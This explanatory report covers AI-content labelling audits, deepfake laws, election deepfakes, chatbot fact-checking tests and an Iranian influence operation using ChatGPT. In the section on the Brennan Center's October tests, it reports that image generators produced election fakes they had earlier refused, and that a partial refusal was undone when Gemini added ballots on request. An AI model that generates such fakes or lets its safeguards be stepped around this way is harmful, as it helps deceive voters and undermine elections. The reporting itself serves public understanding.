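The best evidence on deployment comes from audits of AI labels. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such material, but they correctly labelled only 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

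Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 using more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, worked out from the results which records each platform seemed to read. Google and OpenAI put their AI notices inside C2PA manifests, while Meta used an older, unsigned tag that the IPTC maintains.

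| Platform | Share labelled | Records it seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not the IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC tag, but not C2PA manifests |

LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest missed only Google's output, because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA record. Most of these failures look like unfinished engineering, which supports the view of Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA but lack the will. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms already read C2PA data but sometimes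 use it only internally.

The audits measured an easy task. Indicator used tools whose makers had promised to mark their output, rather than open models, and did not try to hide the marks. The audits also did not test whether platforms show readers a news photographer's manifest, which matters most for answering a false denial. A platform that discards OpenAI's manifest may well discard the photographer's too, but nobody has published a comparable count.

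### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. The requirement has covered new AI systems since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that grace period is over, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that ignores the requirement risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

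Those who use the systems have a separate duty. Since August, anyone covered by the Act who publishes a deepfake has had to label it clearly, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code of practice is voluntary and sets out practical ways to comply. Material in circulation before 2 August needs no new mark, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

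California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. It requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users, as the state counts them, to put a hidden disclosure in everything their systems generate, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool that recognises their output. Young and colleagues describe further duties under the law as it stood in January 2026. From January 2027, large platforms must detect and display provenance records, and websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer models that don't put a lasting mark in their output. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in California must give users the option of adding provenance data.

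The rule on hosting websites targets the open models that escape marking today, though it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. The rule on cameras is closest to the authentication view, because most of the other duties concern synthetic media, and a missing AI mark does not show that a picture is genuine.

Companies complied poorly at first. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detection tools from thirteen AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. Recognising its own images is much easier for a company than detecting deepfakes in general, because it can design the mark it will later look for.

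Young and colleagues object on different grounds to the California law's call for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Novices can already remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones with little loss of quality. The law could also lead platforms to display older, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed manifests as if the two were equally reliable.

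### Genuine footage without a signature

If authentication succeeds, people may start to distrust anything unsigned. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file. Young and colleagues expect the same reaction as signed media become common, and say it might harm ordinary people who film atrocities. Such witnesses may own old phones or have no internet connection. An official accused of a crime could then use the missing signature as an excuse to dismiss the footage, even though the system was meant to reduce the liar's dividend.

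Supporters answer that signing should work offline and become a standard feature of cheap phones, and that websites should describe an unsigned file as unverified without suggesting that it is fake. Both changes would help, but they would do little for older recordings or for a witness who deliberately removes the provenance record.

Some witnesses have good reason to remove provenance records from their footage. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from WITNESS, a group that generally supports transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require production software that creates C2PA records, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes those details into the file, the record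 that proves her footage is genuine could also identify her to the company she filmed.

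## Checking false news in newsrooms and on platforms

A reporter who receives a filmmaker's footage without a provenance record can still check it by asking for the unedited files, comparing them with other records of the same place and date, and looking for a second witness. Some researchers think such checks have done more to limit AI propaganda than any analysis of files.

Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute in Toronto supplies much of the evidence for this view. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that detection researchers spent nearly a decade preparing for the wrong threat, a fake video of a public figure that swings an election or destroys trust in footage. She found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, the UK or the European Union. Deepfakes did circulate, but journalists, fact-checkers and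 ordinary users exposed most of them. Meanwhile, harm grew from fake sexual images of private people and scams that use cloned voices.

### What detection researchers prepared for

To measure the field's priorities, Raza ran 40 keyword searches in a database of academic publications and filtered the results by topic, citations and venue, which left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. A program then sorted the papers by threat, using weighted keywords in their titles and abstracts. It found no specific threat in 49 papers, many of them surveys or work on provenance. Of the other 389, 276 (71%) concerned video of public figures and 111 concerned audio. One dealt with intimate images of private people, one with fakes that spread through messaging apps, and none with live calls.

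Raza admits that her search found few papers from security conferences, and that nobody labelled a sample by hand to check the program's classifications. She made the program settle ties in favour of the smaller categories. She calculates that papers on video of public figures would still make up about half of the 389 even if every doubtful classification were wrong.

Her definition of the largest category is a bigger problem because it includes papers that use the standard face-forgery benchmarks, some of which feature paid actors. The detectors' developers may have wanted them to work on anyone's face. The 71% therefore measures how much of the research focused on swapped and animated faces, and is weaker evidence of how much concerned politics.

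### Did checking prevent the harm?

Raza finds little support for the argument that 2024 went well because the detection field had prepared. Fact-checkers identified a fake recording in Slovakia from its context, and reporters and law enforcement traced a robocall that imitated Joe Biden. The major platforms' transparency reports for 2024 do not describe deepfake detectors running on the necessary scale. She also points out that nobody has documented fakes that would have done damage if detectors had not suppressed them.

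The same standard makes it hard to credit journalists instead. Fakes that nobody exposed are missing from the record, and those that journalists did expose might have been harmless anyway. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that commentators exaggerated AI's effect on the 2024 elections, because mass persuasion is hard, target audiences are difficult to reach, and people's circumstances and culture shape their votes more than AI content does. If they are right, most political deepfakes would have failed even if no journalist had looked at them. Although the 2024 record is good evidence that people can identify fakes without forensic software, it does little to show that their work saved an election.

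### Slovakia, Ireland and the US midterms

Slovakia's election in September 2023 is the hardest case for Raza's account. Fortune (2023) reported that AI-generated recordings imitated a liberal candidate days before the vote. He was Michal Šimečka, whose party came second. The recordings appeared during the quiet period before the vote, when Slovak media had to stop covering the campaign. Raza classes the case as audio, so it does not contradict her claim about video, and she accepts that where synthetic media has plausibly affected an outcome, it has been audio. The party's defeat does not prove that the recordings caused it. But the episode shows a weakness in relying on journalists, because a forger can release a fake when journalists are unable to respond.

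Fake audio is also cheap and quick to make. The Biden robocall, which urged people in New Hampshire to "save your vote" for the general election, reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

A case from Ireland's 2025 presidential election was much closer to the threat that detection researchers had expected. A fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing, and urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly won, but Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, believes such a video would move "a significant amount of votes" in a British election (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Rangarajan wants more modern election laws, and the Irish result does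 not directly support his forecast.

However, misuse of AI can do harm without changing an election result. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* accepts that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, but argues that such misuse is gradually eroding public trust in elections. Voters may become less willing to believe genuine footage even when a candidate wins comfortably. Only repeated surveys could measure this loss of trust, and they would have to separate the effect of deepfakes from many other reasons for distrust.

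The US midterms of November 2026 came six months after Raza's paper. The American Prospect (2026) reported that during the campaign the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters. A fact-checker would find that the posts were real but the video of him reading them was fabricated. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), though AI did not necessarily produce all of them. Two days after the vote, Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaign chatbots,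 which involve no forged recordings, may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

### From the Fake News Challenge to chatbots

The Fake News Challenge, the competition the 2018 report cited, gave programs a headline and an article's text. The programs had to classify the article as agreeing with the headline, disagreeing with it, discussing it without taking a side, or being unrelated to it.

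A program that accurately sorts articles into those that support a claim and those that dispute it can save a fact-checker hours. It cannot judge whether the claim is true, because it only compares the text of each article with the claim. If one website had falsely reported Connolly's withdrawal and twenty others had copied the story, the program would have counted all of them as supporting the claim. A fact-checker would still have to find out which sources had their own evidence.

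A modern chatbot can search the web, read what it finds and give a verdict on a claim. About half of US adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to look for information, according to a Pew survey from June 2026 cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

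Other tests from 2026 are much more favourable. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots with misleading claims about US elections. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

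These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can reject a conspiracy theory and still get a detail wrong. The choice of claims also affects the results. NPR's journalists used false stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, so a chatbot with web access could have found the correction. In a trial that covered newer claims, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact identified 39 major chatbot errors in five months. Most of the models it asked wrongly described an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

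Chatbots therefore seem better at passing on fact-checks than at replacing fact-checkers. They also depend on what fact-checkers and public bodies keep online. ISD found that chatbots mostly cited government sources for ordinary election questions and news media for misleading ones. The Trump administration has removed various publications, leaving what Tech Policy Press (2026) calls an "information void".

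### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested chatbots on claims and pictures for its study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* The researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, taken from the profiles and posts of election deniers. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*), but they made smaller mistakes. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

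The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and sound. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the team asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. They failed again after California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August. One reason is that most chatbots do not look for the digital labels the law requires (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

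A chatbot did better in the Purdue study, probably because those videos had already circulated and it could look them up. The Brennan Center's fakes were new, so there was nothing about them online. A voter who sees a fake in its first hour also has nothing online to check it against.

Fact-checkers also cannot count on AI companies to reduce the supply of fakes. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators in October, only one company showed real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI, however, produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. Partial refusals were easy to undo. When Runway drew a ballot-tampering scene with ordinary mail instead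 of ballots, Gemini added the ballots on request.

### Seven reporters who did not exist

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian influence operation, which it named "Bogus Bylines", in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to small media outlets around the world. They placed almost 100 articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* reports that 12 outlets published or republished them. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the network also generated social media comments portraying Iran as a victim and Israel as an unreliable ally.

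The British site Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of the articles under four of the false names and later took down the author pages. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. The section's rules forbid members from pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when NPR published its report.

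Different safeguards could have interrupted the operation at each step.

| Step | Check that could have caught it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the personas and polishing articles with ChatGPT | OpenAI monitors accounts for signs of influence operations | The operators switch to an open model on their own computers |
| Pitching to editors | The editor phones a former employer or colleague of the writer | A small outlet lacks the time, or an accomplice answers |
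| Publishing the article | A fact-checker tests each claim | A slanted article contains only true statements |
| Posting in an open community section | The site verifies identity before a first post | The rule also shuts out honest people who need anonymity |
| Republication elsewhere | The next outlet makes its own check on the author | The editor trusts a byline that others have printed |
| Mass commenting | The platform looks for accounts that act together | AI varies the wording and the accounts post at different times |

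A video call with the supposed reporter is a weaker check than it once was. Raza describes a 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was synthetic. An editor would do better to contact someone she already knows who has worked with the reporter.

Image authentication would not have exposed the invented authors. If Middle East Monitor had attached Content Credentials to every article, the signatures would have been valid, because the site did publish the articles. A signed photograph beside the text would have shown which camera took it, but not whether the writer existed. Operatives in a Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed the same day said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement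 killed Poles and Jews. At least one event took place, so any photograph of it would have been genuine. After a Polish report on the event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

The Iranian case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on newsrooms, because editors were the main safeguard and some of them let the articles through. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said that AI did not solve propagandists' main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way, according to Michigan Public (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that the company shut down another Iranian operation that summer and saw no sign that its content had reached a meaningful audience. By 2026 the operators had partly solved the problem Nimmo described by using the audience and reputation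 of real outlets. OpenAI's investigators judged that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts, but they did not show that the articles changed anyone's opinion.

### Verification desks and community notes

Large news organisations employ verification specialists who investigate the story behind a file as well as the file itself. In 2025 a picture spread that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing charges in a corruption scandal, in Portugal. NDTV reported that Google's AI mode had identified it as authentic. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP traced the picture to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator. His admission was stronger evidence than any detector could have supplied. But the picture had drawn more than a million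 views, according to RNZ (2025), and he added the words "AI generated" only after seeing how many people had shared it.

Finding out who made a picture takes staff and time, so journalists in a hurry may use detection software instead. But in a test reported in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), five leading tools together labelled genuine images as AI-generated 13.33% of the time.

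Platforms have moved some of this work from professionals to volunteers. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which independent fact-checkers rated posts and Meta showed false ones to fewer people. It said it would instead adopt community notes, a system that X already used. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes, but a note does not reduce a post's reach.

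X's algorithm treats each rating of a note as the sum of several parts, including how generous the rater usually is, how closely the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and how helpful the note is to people in general. It displays the note only if the last part is high enough. A note that one political side likes and the other rejects therefore stays hidden, which makes it harder for either side to control which notes appear and may help readers trust the ones that do. This also delays notes, because each has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree, and on the most divisive claims they may never agree.

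### Three-hour alerts

The UK's Electoral Commission is developing a faster system for responding to deepfakes. During a campaign, software will scan social media posts and flag possible deepfakes for staff to review. The commission will then warn the candidate or party concerned, ideally within three hours of the first post. Rangarajan chose that limit because three hours is roughly how long a post takes to go viral, according to Ball. The commission will not try to identify the culprit first, since that can take weeks or months.

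In a pilot during the local elections of May 2026, software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of them "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. Only about 7% of the flags led to a referral, but the software narrowed three million posts to a number that staff could read. The figures do not include how many misleading posts the software missed. Rangarajan said that the posts it found had no "giant effect", so the pilot tested the procedure more than its value in a crisis.

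Even a prompt alert could come after many people have seen the fake, and the candidate must then publish a denial that voters believe. If a fake claims that a candidate has withdrawn, as in Connolly's case, the commission can at least confirm officially that the election is going ahead, but it does not intend to settle ordinary disputes between candidates. Rangarajan also doubts that the commission is the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and thinks others could do it better if they shared their results.
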